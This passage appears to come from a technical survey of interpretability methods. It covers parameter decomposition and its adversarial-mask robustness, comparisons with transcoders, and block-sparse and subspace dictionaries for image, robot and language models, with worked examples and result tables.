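$$\frac1N\Big\lVert W-\sum_c u_cv_c^\top\Big\rVert_2^2+\beta_1\,\mathbb E_r\,D\big(f(x\mid W'(r)),\,f(x\mid W)\big)+\beta_3\sum_c|g_c(x)|^p$$

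An auxiliary term, with weight $\beta_2$, repeats the middle one with masks in only one layer at a time.

### A lookup table that passes the weaker tests

The condition on combinations is needed because a spurious decomposition can meet the other conditions. This decomposition has one part for each training input, chosen to give the right output on that input, and only that part is marked as important there.

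Take a layer that copies its input, so that its weights are the two-by-two identity matrix, and let the training data consist of three inputs of length 1: $a=(1,0)$, $b=(0.6,0.8)$ and $c=(-0.6,0.8)$. The made-up parts are

$$aa^\top=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad bb^\top=\begin{pmatrix}0.36&0.48\\0.48&0.64\end{pmatrix},\qquad cc^\top=\begin{pmatrix}0.36&-0.48\\-0.48&0.64\end{pmatrix}$$

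Each of the three parts has rank one and reproduces its own input exactly, so the layer seems to need only one part per input. Their sum has 1.72 and 1.28 on the diagonal, so it is not the identity. A fourth part with −0.72 and −0.28 on the diagonal corrects the sum and is not needed on any input. The decomposition is faithful to the weights and extremely sparse, but it is only a table of the training data, which would grow with every new input and does not show that the layer copies.

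Partial masks expose the failure. On input $a$, the part for $b$ is supposedly irrelevant, but at half strength it adds (0.18, 0.24), changing the output from (1, 0) to (1.18, 0.24). The failure appears only if the masks can vary independently. If all three unneeded parts shared one mask value, the output on $a$ would stay exactly right at every setting, because the correction cancels the other two.

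A decomposition into two parts, each copying one coordinate, passes the test. On $a$ the layer needs only the first part, and the second contributes nothing at any strength. On $b$ and $c$ it needs both, so it uses 1.67 parts per input on average, compared with 1 for the lookup table. A sparsity penalty alone would therefore choose the table, which is also why larger dictionaries of latents keep splitting features. Parameter decomposition should not split them this way, because its parts must also pass the test.

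Bushnaq and colleagues ran nearly this experiment. They put an identity matrix into the middle of the network with five features in two dimensions and gave the method 20 parts to use on it, of which it used two. In a larger version with ten dimensions it used ten, while the attribution-based method failed on such networks. In the smaller network, the two parts need not copy one coordinate each, since any pair that adds up to the identity would work, so they should be read together as a single rank-two mechanism.

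The stochastic method also recovered the columns of the original toy network almost perfectly and without shrinkage. In the network with 100 functions, the first method had split the output matrix into about 100 parts, one per function, while the stochastic method found a single mechanism of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues think the single mechanism is right, but they say they had been unsure what the true mechanisms were, so the test had no agreed answer for that matrix.

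The network is also less instructive than it first seemed. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2026) traces the network's apparent ability to compute more functions than it has neurons to an unintended mixing of inputs in the training labels. Removing the mixing eliminated the advantage. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) describes a version trained to avoid large errors, which seems to compute in superposition and would make a better test.

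### Worst-case masks

Random masks are too weak a check for language models, because the condition has to hold for every combination of masks and random sampling mostly tests typical ones. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, April 2026; preprint October 2026) found that after training with random masks alone, a deliberate search could find masks that made the model predict worse than random guessing. The third version of the method, adversarial parameter decomposition, therefore trains against such a search. An adversary adjusts $r$ by gradient ascent to make the output as wrong as possible, and the parts and importances are trained to limit the error.

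The new version also changes how it measures simplicity, because rank one does not guarantee that a part has one job. If two unrelated mechanisms write along the same direction $u$ and read along $v_1$ and $v_2$, their sum $u(v_1+v_2)^\top$ still has rank one. Bushnaq and colleagues saw parts that seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the activation pointed with or against the reading direction. The usual sparsity penalty gives no reason to separate them. They added one that grows slightly faster than a part's use. If $s_c$ is the part's total importance over a batch of text (with each value raised to the power $p$), the penalty is proportional to

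$$\sum_c s_c\log_2(1+s_c)$$

A part that matters at eight positions has a penalty of 8 log₂ 9, or about 25.4. Two parts that matter at four positions each have a combined penalty of about 18.6, so splitting now lowers the total.

| Requirement | Attribution-based (January 2025) | Stochastic (June 2025) | Adversarial (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts add up to the weights | Squared difference | Squared difference | Squared difference, plus a leftover part for each matrix |
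| Few parts per input | Keep the $k$ parts with the largest attributions | Penalty on causal importance | Penalty on causal importance |
| Any unneeded subset is removable | No separate term | Random masks | Random and worst-case masks |
| Each part is simple | Penalty on singular values | Rank one | Rank one, plus a penalty on frequent use |

The leftover part is what remains of a matrix after subtracting all the other parts. Its importance is always zero, so the adversary can switch it on or off. The method trains it to be small.

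The importances now come from one large transformer that reads the activations before all the weight matrices. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the language model being decomposed. A network of that size could do much of the computation itself by choosing which parts to switch on. Bushnaq and colleagues report that training on the chosen parts alone makes near-perfect reconstruction trivial without capturing more of the model's computation. Random and adversarial masks guard against this because they switch other parts back on by amounts that the importance network does not control.

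### A four-layer language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with 67 million parameters that they had trained on the Pile, a large collection of mixed text. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which hold 28 million of those parameters, into 38,912 rank-one parts, of which about 10,000 ended up in use. On average, 205 of the parts in use, or 2.1%, had an importance above zero at each position in a text.

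| Parts switched on | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without the leftovers | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Each part at a random strength its importance allows | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The last column uses a harsh measure that Gao and colleagues introduced for autoencoders. Even the first step, from 2.71 to 2.72, counts as a loss of almost a fifth of the compute. Bushnaq and colleagues compare their figures with the 10% for GPT-4's largest autoencoder, which replaced only one layer. As they partly concede, this comparison means little because the two models may differ in how efficiently they use compute.

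The gap between the third and fourth rows is more informative. When the parts marked unneeded are switched on at random strengths, the loss falls from 2.94 to 2.84, so together they still account for some of the model's ability to predict.

The parts seem about as readable as the latents of ordinary transcoders, because they scored about as well on the intruder test once the researchers ignored importances below 0.1.

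The method offers something new for attention, which autoencoders and transcoders have had trouble with. In one layer, one part of the query matrix and one part of the key matrix together direct attention to the previous token and other recent ones. One head does this most strongly, but both parts have substantial weight in several heads. Removing the query part greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing any other query part changed little. A head-by-head analysis would have described this as several separate behaviours.

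Those two parts matter at 96.7% and 99.8% of positions, which bears on an objection raised when *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* appeared on the AI Alignment Forum. A reader argued that the method relies on each part mattering for few tokens, while the circuits most worth finding, such as those behind deliberate deception, might be active much of the time. The reply on the sister site LessWrong cited the previous-token parts as evidence that the method can find mechanisms in constant use, but conceded that it would struggle to separate the circuits in a layer if many were in use at every position of every text. That is a large concession, because nobody knows how common such circuits are.

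### The same number of parts, but different ones

To test for feature splitting, Bushnaq and colleagues trained decompositions with half, one, two and four times the baseline number of available parts. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas transcoders with 4,000 and 32,000 latents used nearly all of them. These counts include only parts that are active at least once in a million tokens. The figure of about 10,000 comes from a different cutoff, so the absolute number is less certain than the finding that it stays nearly constant. The stochastic version had appeared to split a matrix too finely under a strong sparsity penalty, but *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* attributes that to a bug that allowed negative importances.

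If the network had a fixed number of mechanisms, one would expect a flat count, which none of the dictionaries in earlier studies showed. Different runs could still find different mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues trained five decompositions from different random seeds and matched each part with its closest counterpart in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for writing directions, 0.52 for reading directions and 0.28 for whole parts. Ordinary per-layer transcoders reached 0.81. Transcoders trained on the model's output, as parameter decomposition is, did slightly worse than the parts, at 0.35 to 0.44.

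This weakens one piece of their evidence against splitting. With their method, 2.7% of units in a small decomposition had more than one match in a large one, compared with 57% for per-layer transcoders. But a unit with no close match cannot have two, so some of the difference may come from poor agreement between runs.

Bushnaq and colleagues aren't sure how much agreement between decompositions matters. A network may have many equally good decompositions, all mechanistically faithful. If so, searching for a single correct one is misguided, and anyone who calls a particular part "the" mechanism for something needs more evidence than its appearance in one run.

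### Against transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four of the model's MLPs at once, either with transcoders or with the parts their method marked important, and measured the rise in loss. At any given sparsity, their method raised the loss less, whether they measured sparsity by active units per matrix, active units per MLP output or active parameters.

The comparison was uneven because the method had been trained to preserve the model's output, while the transcoders had been trained to reproduce each layer's activations. When the transcoders were also trained on the output, the method lost its advantage, and the best transcoders had the smaller rise in loss, for example 0.23 against about 0.42.

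These transcoders did well only in the setting they were trained in. When several layers have replacements, each replacement can read either the original model's activations or activations that contain the errors of earlier replacements. Transcoders trained on the original activations raised the loss by as little as 0.18 in that setting, but by 2.9 to 3.5 when earlier errors reached them. Those trained with the errors raised it by 0.32 in their own setting and by 1.6 to 2.2 in the other. Parameter decomposition raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 in both settings, and also when it replaced one MLP at a time.

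A transcoder that works only when its neighbours make the errors present during its training is compensating for those errors, not just imitating its MLP. This is the false mechanism that Olah warned about, observed in a real language model. The stability of parameter decomposition is weaker evidence that it is faithful, because it was trained with random and adversarial masks on random subsets of the matrices. This prepared it for both settings, and none of the transcoders had such training. The comparison did not include a transcoder trained on all the settings together, which would have been fairer.

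### Editing single parts

Editing a part tests the decomposition on something it was not trained to do. If a part reads from one direction and writes to another, changing what it writes should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues edited a part involved in predicting emoticons so that it promoted the letter "o", and the model's predictions shifted accordingly. Ordinary fine-tuning did somewhat better. The researchers say they chose this example because few parts seemed to handle emoticons.

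*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) gives a more exact version. Its method decomposes only what the network uses on chosen inputs and lets the leftover part of each matrix absorb everything else. Christensen and Smith (2025) had tried something similar with the stochastic method in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. They decomposed GPT-2 small on two sentences about athletes and found parts whose removal made the model less likely to connect Kobe Bryant with basketball or Tiger Woods with golf. But with so few inputs, training constrains the parts only along the directions those inputs use. Vigouroux and Sharkey showed the resulting problem in a 12-layer model, where parts trained only on two lines of Python reproduced those lines correctly, but removing any of these parts disturbed unrelated text.

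To prevent this, they trained on ordinary text at the same time, with the leftover parts always switched on there. On the chosen inputs, an adversary could switch the leftovers off, so the new parts had to work without them. The two lines were "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers usually complete with "np" and "pd". The decomposition found 248 parts, some specific to one line. Vigouroux and Sharkey then picked two pairs of these, one in an attention layer and one in an MLP, and swapped what the two parts in each pair write. The edited model completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np", including inside natural code, and its predictions hardly changed on most other tokens. They tried only these two pairs, so they did not select the result from many attempts. They note that short memorised phrases are an easy case.

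The targeted method also makes larger decompositions practical. Decomposing the four-layer model for CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages, took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and produced 1,638 parts instead of 9,972. A model using only these parts stayed fairly close to the original on CSS but failed on English and Python.

Causal importance can miss a circuit that the network runs. Suppose two circuits produce the same answer and either would be enough on its own. A decomposition can mark one as important and the other as removable, and the output will stay the same under every combination of masks. The description then omits the second circuit, because causal importance depends on what the output requires rather than what took part in producing it. Vigouroux and Sharkey say that no version of the method has solved this problem, which may be worse in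 the targeted version because the leftover parts can absorb the second circuit unnoticed.

### How much robustness faithfulness requires

The condition on masks is exact, and a single bad combination refutes it. By that standard, the decomposition of the four-layer model fails. In the test, the adversary had to use one setting for each part across 128 texts and could improve it over a fixed number of steps:

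| Adversary's steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. By 160 steps, switching only the parts marked unneeded makes the model far worse than this uniform model. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* accordingly describes the requirement as only partially satisfied.

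Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would be the wrong goal. A network in superposition has many idle circuits, and each adds a little interference. Suppose 100 idle parts each push an output by 0.1, half of them up and half down. If each part is kept at a random strength, the pushes nearly cancel, leaving a typical error of about 0.3. An adversary that keeps only the upward ones gets an error of 5. With 400 such parts, the typical error doubles to about 0.6, while the worst case grows to 20. A method required to withstand the worst case would have to count all these parts as important, and the description would no longer be short.

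The argument holds for a single text, but it explains less of the failure than it might seem to, because the adversary had to use the same settings across 128 texts so that it could not tune them to the noise in any one. Bushnaq and colleagues do not attribute the failure to noise alone, and suspect that training against a better adversary could achieve much higher robustness.

How much is enough depends for them on what someone wants to do with the parts. One aim is to combine explanations. If the set of parts $S_1$ accounts for the output on one input and $S_2$ for the output on another, then a network with both sets should still be right on each:

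$$f\Big(x_1\,\Big|\,\sum_{i\in S_1}\theta_i\Big)\approx f\Big(x_1\,\Big|\,\sum_{i\in S_1\cup S_2}\theta_i\Big)$$

where $\theta_i$ is a part written as a full set of weights, and likewise for $x_2$. The lookup table fails this badly. For such purposes, they suggest, a decomposition is robust enough if it survives the combinations that people are likely to try. This is reasonable advice for practice, but it turns a condition that can fail into one with no stated threshold. A fixed number of steps and a largest acceptable divergence, named before training, would restore a test.

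### From parts to a computation

Simplicity has no agreed measure either. Bushnaq and colleagues use rank and frequency of use as stand-ins, with no reason to think them the best ones. They minimise the length of a description of the weights that a prediction needs, while a reader wants a short description of the computation those weights carry out. The shortest description of one may not give the shortest description of the other, as the rank-one part with two jobs shows. Their method for grouping parts into larger mechanisms also has a setting that trades the number of groups against their complexity, which they did not tune carefully. It groups only parts that matter at the same position in the text, so it cannot join the steps of a circuit that works across positions.

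According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, the note on interference weights by Olah and colleagues questions whether mechanisms combine by addition in the weights, which it says attribution-based decomposition assumes. For example, if some weights exist only to cancel interference between two mechanisms, it is unclear which part of the decomposition they belong to.

Even a perfect list of parts would not explain the computation. Bushnaq and colleagues built attribution graphs with parts as nodes, for behaviours such as closing brackets and choosing "his" or "her". The edges come from gradients, which measure how much a small change in one part affects another on a given prompt. These graphs are not enough to compute the model's output. Gradients can also be misleading, because when an attention head already puts nearly all its weight on one token, a small change upstream has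 almost no effect. The edge is then weak even if removing the upstream part would change the output a lot.

The graph does not show the function by which parts combine. Suppose two parts feed the same ReLU neuron, one adding 2 to its input and the other subtracting 1. Alone, the first gives an output of 2 and the second an output of 0, but together they give 1, not the 2 we would get by summing their separate effects. With a dozen parts per neuron, there are many more possible interactions. Bushnaq and colleagues made a preliminary study of such interactions in their model and found them simpler than they could have been. They suspect the masks are responsible, because parts that interact heavily would be hard to remove in arbitrary combinations, but they call the evidence far from definitive.

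## 2026: dictionaries whose units are subspaces

The current version of parameter decomposition uses rank-one parts, so it splits a two-dimensional mechanism into two parts that a reader must recombine. Similarly, when sparse autoencoders tile a circle, such as the one representing the days of the week, with many latents, someone has to work out afterwards which latents belong together. In 2026 several research groups built this step into the dictionary by making each unit a small subspace that can hold the whole circle.

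### Activations as sums of points on manifolds

The most developed of these methods starts from a model of activations that Bhalla and colleagues proposed. An activation $x$ is a sum of points, each on a different low-dimensional manifold, and only a small set $S$ of the $M$ manifolds contributes to any one activation:

$$x=\sum_{i\in S}m_i,\qquad m_i\in\mathcal M_i,\qquad |S|\ll M$$

The activation for "Tuesday" in a French news report might combine a point on the weekday circle with points that mark the language and the type of text. Explaining it requires knowing which manifolds are present and where the activation lies on each. The list of manifolds should be short, but the coordinates on each manifold need not be sparse, since a point on the circle halfway between two axes is no more complicated than a point on an axis.

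Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, built the block-sparse featurizer on this model. They add the assumption that each manifold lies within a flat subspace of only $b$ dimensions. This asks for more than a low-dimensional manifold. A position on a helix is a single number, but the helix takes up three dimensions of space, and a longer curve could wind through hundreds. If the rows of the matrix $D_g$ are $b$ directions that span subspace $g$, and $z_g$ holds the $b$ coordinates within it, then

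$$x=\sum_{g\in S}z_gD_g+\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Suppose also that each block of coordinates is zero with probability $1-\pi$ and otherwise equally likely to lie anywhere in a ball of radius $R$. The most probable coordinates for a given activation are then those that minimise

$$\frac12\Big\lVert x-\sum_g z_gD_g\Big\rVert_2^2+\lambda\,\#\{g: z_g\neq0\},\qquad \lambda=\sigma^2\log\Big(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,\mathrm{vol}(\mathcal B_R)\Big)$$

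The second term counts the active blocks, regardless of how many coordinates each block uses. With $b=1$, it counts latents, as L0 does. The derivation supports the form of this penalty better than its size, because the volume of a ball depends on the units used to measure the activations. In practice, researchers set the number of active blocks $k$ or tune the penalty.

### Keeping or dropping a whole block

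Finding the exact minimum would require trying too many combinations of blocks, so Fel and colleagues approximate it in three ways. All three compute the coordinates with a linear map and use only the length $\lVert z_g\rVert$ to decide which blocks to keep.

- The vanilla version keeps the $k$ longest blocks and learns its reading and writing directions separately.
- The Grassmannian version also keeps the $k$ longest, but the directions within a block must be perpendicular and of length 1. It reads and writes along the same directions, apart from one overall scale.
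- The group lasso version shrinks every block towards zero by a learned threshold and drops those that reach it, with a training penalty on the sum of the lengths. With a threshold of 1, the block (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (2.4, 3.2), and the block (0.3, 0.4) disappears.

The selection uses the length because the axes inside a block are arbitrary. One can rotate them by any orthogonal matrix $Q$ and rotate the coordinates to match:

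$$z_gD_g=(z_gQ^\top)(QD_g)$$

Rotating a block's axes, and its coordinates $z_g$ to match, leaves the block's contribution unchanged. For the weekday plane, an axis through Monday and one perpendicular to it describe the circle exactly as well as the same pair turned by 20 degrees. A penalty on single coordinates would favour some of these equivalent descriptions over others, but the length of $z_g$ is the same in all of them. The unit is therefore the subspace, and no single axis has a meaning of its own. When a block is active, the length of $z_g$ shows how strongly the concept is present, and the position within the block shows which value the concept has. Fel and colleagues plot these positions using the main directions of variation in the block's contributions.

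Penalising total strength gives a dictionary an incentive to tile a circle. Selecting blocks by length also removes this incentive, because a block has the same length everywhere on the circle. The coordinates must be allowed to be negative, since a ReLU would keep only a quarter of the plane.

### Recovering shapes known in advance

Fel and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data that follow the model, so the right answer was known. They placed 128 shapes in a 128-dimensional space. Half were line segments, and the rest were circles, disks, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls and helices. Each data point was a sum of points from four shapes. After training, they matched each shape to the block whose activity best predicted its presence, and measured how much of the variance in the shape's contribution that block reproduced.

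The three versions scored between 0.93 and 0.97. An ordinary autoencoder scored 0.53, even though Fel and colleagues evaluated it on as many of its best-fitting latents as each shape had dimensions. An oracle given the true subspaces and told which were active scored 0.99. The blocks can clearly learn such data, and an ordinary autoencoder cannot represent the shapes in single units. But the data matched the assumptions exactly and contained no noise, and Fel and colleagues reported each method at its best settings. For the vanilla version, that meant four active blocks for four active shapes, and the corresponding number for a real network is unknown.

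### Choosing the block size by counting bits

Real activations have no answer key, and reconstruction error cannot set the block size, because larger blocks always reconstruct better. Fel and colleagues therefore turned to description length, which Ayonrinde and colleagues had used to choose a dictionary's width. With $G$ blocks, $k$ of them active, sending an activation takes

$$L(x)=\log_2\binom Gk+L(z)+L(r)+\frac1N L(D)$$

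bits. The terms stand for the names of the active blocks, their coordinates, the remaining error $r$, and a share of the dictionary spread over $N$ activations. A number with variance $\sigma^2$, sent to within a squared error of $\delta$, takes $\tfrac12\log_2(\sigma^2/\delta)$ bits, or none if $\sigma^2$ is below $\delta$.

For example, suppose that there are 4,096 concepts, each with values spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, and that one is active. The permitted squared error is 0.05, or 5% of the variance. A dictionary can give each concept one two-dimensional block. Identifying the active block takes 12 bits. Each coordinate has a variance of ½, so encoding both with a squared error of 0.025 each takes another 4.3 bits.

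A dictionary can also give each concept eight latents, 45 degrees apart, for 32,768 in all. The two latents nearest a point on the circle reproduce it exactly. Identifying the pair takes 29 bits, and encoding their strengths, which have a variance of about 0.085 each, takes another 1.8 bits. If only the nearest latent is active, identifying it takes 15 bits. Every point is within 22.5 degrees of a latent, so a fixed strength, which doesn't need to be encoded, already gives an average error of about 0.05.

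| How the circle is stored | Names | Numbers | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One two-dimensional block | 12.0 | 4.3 | 16.3 |
| Eight latents, two active | 29.0 | 1.8 | 30.8 |
| Eight latents, one active | 15.0 | 0 | 15.0 |

The block takes about half as many bits as the pair of latents, which reflects the contrast Fel and colleagues stress between naming $k$ blocks and naming $kb$ latents. The single latent takes slightly fewer bits still, because position on a circle is one number and the block's code uses bits on two, as if the point could lie anywhere in the plane. This advantage depends on the fixed radius. If the points form a bell-shaped cloud with the same variance, the code must also include the single latent's strength. The single latent's total rises to 16.5 bits and its error to about 0.075, so the block is both shorter and more accurate. The weekday circles vary in strength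 and are closer to this second case.

Fel and colleagues compared full description lengths on the last layer of DINOv3, an image model, using 96 configurations of each version. To choose a tolerable error, they first degraded the activations gradually. Image classification and segmentation hardly suffered until only about 80% of the variance was left, while depth estimation needed about 90%. At the 80% level, the Grassmannian version gave the shortest descriptions with blocks of two to four dimensions, and every such block code was shorter than the one-dimensional version. For the vanilla version, the best block size was between one and three, so at some settings a plain autoencoder with signed latents did as well as any. Description length changed little near the best sizes, and Fel and colleagues are more confident in the direction of the effect than in any particular size.

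They also measured how much of its space each block uses. The stable rank of a block is 1 if all its variation lies along one direction and $b$ if the variation is spread evenly over all $b$. The average was between two and four even with 16 dimensions available, so they conclude that DINOv3's concepts are typically two- to four-dimensional. By a second measure, based on entropy, vanilla and Grassmannian blocks of 16 dimensions use about 60 to 66% of them, or roughly ten. The stable rank gives most weight to the strongest direction, so it describes where most of the variation lies and leaves out a long tail of weaker directions.

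### One block for every curve

The curve detectors in InceptionV1 serve as a test case because much was already known about them from work by Nick Cammarata and colleagues in 2020. Each neuron responds to curves in a narrow range of orientations, with gaps between the ranges. Sparse autoencoder latents fill most of the gaps, but each latent still covers only some of the orientations. A single 16-dimensional Grassmannian block was active for curves at every orientation.

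Having the whole circle in one unit allowed Fel and colleagues to ask how the network lays it out. They swept an artificial curve through every orientation $\theta$ and split the block's contribution into waves:

$$m(\theta)=\sum_{\omega\ge1}\big(a_\omega\cos\omega\theta+b_\omega\sin\omega\theta\big)$$

The first wave, which repeats once per full turn, carried 59% of the variance, the second 18% and the third 12%. The second wave is the same for a curve and for that curve turned by 180 degrees, which would explain why some curve neurons respond alike to both. Any function of an angle can be written as a sum of waves, so their presence alone proves little. Fel and colleagues therefore fed the same block a pure circle with noise of matching strength, and the second and third waves then carried only 0.04% each. The network's own activations contain even more of the second and third waves than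 the block does, so the block simplifies the shape a little.

In DINOv3, they found a block whose length tracked the true brightness of a scene. To find it, they rendered twelve objects while moving an artificial sun, and searched for blocks whose contributions varied with the lighting across all twelve. The match held for every object and at every height of the sun. Because they used the lighting to search, the result shows that such a block exists but is little evidence of how often blocks line up with physical quantities. They also moved the activations of SDXL, an image generator, to different positions within a block for pretzels, which changed the kind of pretzel it drew.

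### Blocks that split a shape between them

*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, August 2026) repeated the artificial test with the Grassmannian version, using 256 three-dimensional blocks for 128 shapes. The average recovery was 0.77, against 0.36 for an ordinary autoencoder with the same number of parameters. Fel and colleagues, who had searched for the best settings, reported much higher figures. Grouping the ordinary autoencoder's latents after training, according to which ones fire together, raised its score to 0.65. When some shapes tended to occur together in the data, the grouped latents' score fell to 0.59, while the blocks' score stayed at 0.77.

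Across ten training runs, recovering a shape took one block, two blocks or more than eight. Lines, spheres, helices and tori almost always took one, while the other shapes stayed intact in some runs and split across blocks in others. Each shape was recovered by a single block in at least one run. Shapes still split when there were exactly as many blocks as shapes, and when there were four times as many. Allowing eight active blocks instead of four made every shape split.

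When a shape was split between two blocks, the blocks were nearly perpendicular, and each held different directions of the shape. This failure differs from that of ordinary latents, which tile a circle by covering different stretches of it. Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 of these block pairs through training. Both blocks began to specialise in the same shape at about the same time, came to overlap at about twice the chance level, and then moved apart. They guess that each block learns only from the examples on which it is active, which strengthens whatever distinguishes it from the other. On this account, once each block covers what the other misses, training does not favour removing either. They say they do not fully understand the process.

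The proposed remedy is a selection rule called Tournament Top-K. For each example, it goes through the blocks from longest to shortest and accepts them until it has $k$. If a block overlaps by more than 0.1 with one already accepted, the rule skips it and records a win for the accepted block. Two blocks that share a shape can no longer be accepted for the same example, so each must learn to reproduce the whole shape, which makes them more alike. If their overlap passes 0.5, the rule from then on excludes the block with fewer wins whenever both are candidates. The 0.1 threshold identifies a real split only about a third of the time, so its decisions are reversible. On the data with correlated shapes, the rule raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 0.77 to 0.90.

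Jerpelea and Ananthram report this large improvement only for artificial data, where they could see which overlaps were real splits and set the thresholds accordingly. In a real network with superposition, two distinct concepts may overlap by more than 0.1, and the rule would then keep them from being active together.

Block size caused the opposite problem. When every block had three dimensions, one block sometimes held up to three line segments with unrelated meanings. Jerpelea and Ananthram calculated that a dictionary with mixed block sizes would have a lower loss if training matched shapes to blocks correctly, but in practice it never did. Larger blocks tend to be longer and so get selected, while correcting for size made the smallest blocks get selected too often. A penalty per dimension and a different activation rule also failed. Each shape ends up in a block early in training, and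 moving it would raise the loss for a long time. The bit count can therefore help choose one size for a whole dictionary, but nobody has shown how to give each concept the size it needs.

The splits also appear in real image models. When Jerpelea and Ananthram ablated blocks of DINOv3 and CLIP, they found most features spread over several blocks and had to remove many at once to see an effect. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (Chang and Krutsylo, 2026) uses labels to address this. It starts the blocks from image regions that contain a known object and rewards one block for reproducing the difference between the object and its surroundings. With 75 blocks on DINOv3, AI judges found a specific shared meaning in 93.4% of the image pairs they compared, against 67.9% for ordinary blocks trained with the same object losses. For object categories left out of the guidance, one block detected 66.1%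 of the images that contained the object, against 59.2%, at a false-alarm rate of about 5%. This gain is small but harder to explain as a copy of the labels. The approach gives up on finding concepts that nobody has named, at least for the guided blocks.

### From images to robots and language

All results so far come from image models or artificial data. Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks would not suit language or video if applied directly, because concepts there may be organised differently, for instance hierarchically or over time.

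*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) applies the method to models that turn camera images and instructions into a robot's movements. Blocks of 16 dimensions had an average stable rank of about 5.3, higher than in DINOv3. In one test, the researchers edited a few units so that the robot reached for a different object from the one named in its instruction. At the word for the object, the edits took an average of 2.15 three-dimensional blocks or 3.5 ordinary latents, and reproduced 83.8% and 81.9%, respectively, of the effect of swapping the full activation. In the layer where the edits changed the model's visual representation, they took 20.4 blocks or 36.3 latents, and reproduced 84.6% and 97.3% of the effect. The 20.4 blocks contain about 61 directions, so using blocks reduced the number of units to inspect but not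 the size of the edit.

The most similar method for language models is the subspace-aware autoencoder of Dalili and Mahdavi. They give a lower bound on the number of directions a standard autoencoder needs to represent a feature within a given error. With one active latent, each halving of the permitted error doubles the bound for a ring and quadruples it for a three-dimensional feature. With three active latents, however, three directions reconstruct the three-dimensional feature perfectly, so the autoencoder does not need to split it among more. The bound therefore matters only if sparsity leaves a concept fewer active latents than it has dimensions.

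Their autoencoder keeps the $s$ longest groups, like the vanilla block-sparse featurizer, and adds a penalty on the size of each group:

$$\frac1n\sum_i\lVert h_i-\hat h_i\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_g\lVert D_gE_g\rVert_*$$

Here $h_i$ is an activation, $\hat h_i$ is its reconstruction, and $E_g$ and $D_g$ are the group's reading and writing matrices. The last term penalizes the sum of the singular values of their product, which pushes the singular values of unneeded dimensions towards zero. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that for a single feature spread evenly over a sphere, every optimal solution uses one group that spans exactly the feature's subspace. The proof does not cover several features at once. In a synthetic test, the penalty cut the dimensions used by groups for one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2, still more than the one dimension needed.

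On GPT-2 small they compared 4,096 groups of six dimensions, 20 of them active, with ordinary and nested autoencoders that had as many directions and as many active numbers:

| Measure | Subspace groups | Other autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | 98.7% | 99.6 to 99.7% |
| Absorption within families such as weekdays or colours | 23.9% | 46.4% or more |
| Naming the family member from one group or up to six latents | 86.2% | 68.9% or less |
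| Automated labelling score | 83.2% | 86.3 to 88.4% |

Absorption fell by about half, and the position within a group shows which weekday or colour is meant. Reconstruction is worse, and the labelling score is lower because a single description fits a whole family of values less well. One GPT-2 group responds to days, months, years and seasons in separate regions of its six dimensions. It could be one unit for time or four concepts in the same group, and the method has no rule for deciding between them.

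In Mistral 7B, one group represents the twelve months in a ring, in calendar order. Removing its subspace from the activation cut the model's probability of naming a month from 86.1% to 40.9% on prompts where a month was expected. On prompts where a month was unlikely, adding a vector within the subspace raised the probability from 5.6% to 78.7%, while random vectors and vectors from a weekday group gave at most 8.3%. The group therefore affects the output as its label suggests. It isn't the only group that represents months, though. Dalili and Mahdavi selected eight groups that respond to month names, compared with 77 latents in an ordinary autoencoder.

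One can also look for manifolds after training, without changing the autoencoder. Bhalla and colleagues found manifolds spread over many local latents in language-model autoencoders. They grouped the latents by statistics of which ones fire together or exclude one another, because their directions alone do not show which belong to the same manifold. One group formed a manifold nobody had looked for, which tracks the degree of measurement error in scientific text.

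### Regions instead of sums

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, start from a different picture, in which activations gather in many separate regions. They use an older statistical model, the mixture of factor analysers. Each region $k$ has a centre $\mu_k$ and a few directions $W_k$ along which activations in that region vary:

$$x=\mu_k+W_kz+\varepsilon$$

The model computes the probability that an activation belongs to each region from how common the region is and how well its centre and directions fit the activation. As with blocks, the axes inside a region are arbitrary, and only the subspace they span is meaningful. Shafran and colleagues trained such mixtures on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, with 1,000 to 32,000 regions of ten dimensions each. Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National" in which position separated sports leagues from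 government bodies, and others were broad, such as one for film genres.

A concept often spans several regions. Of 670 regions examined, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20% with all three. For example, the regions for happiness, surprise and other emotions were near one another. The method splits broad concepts too, but it keeps the pieces close together, where a search can find them.

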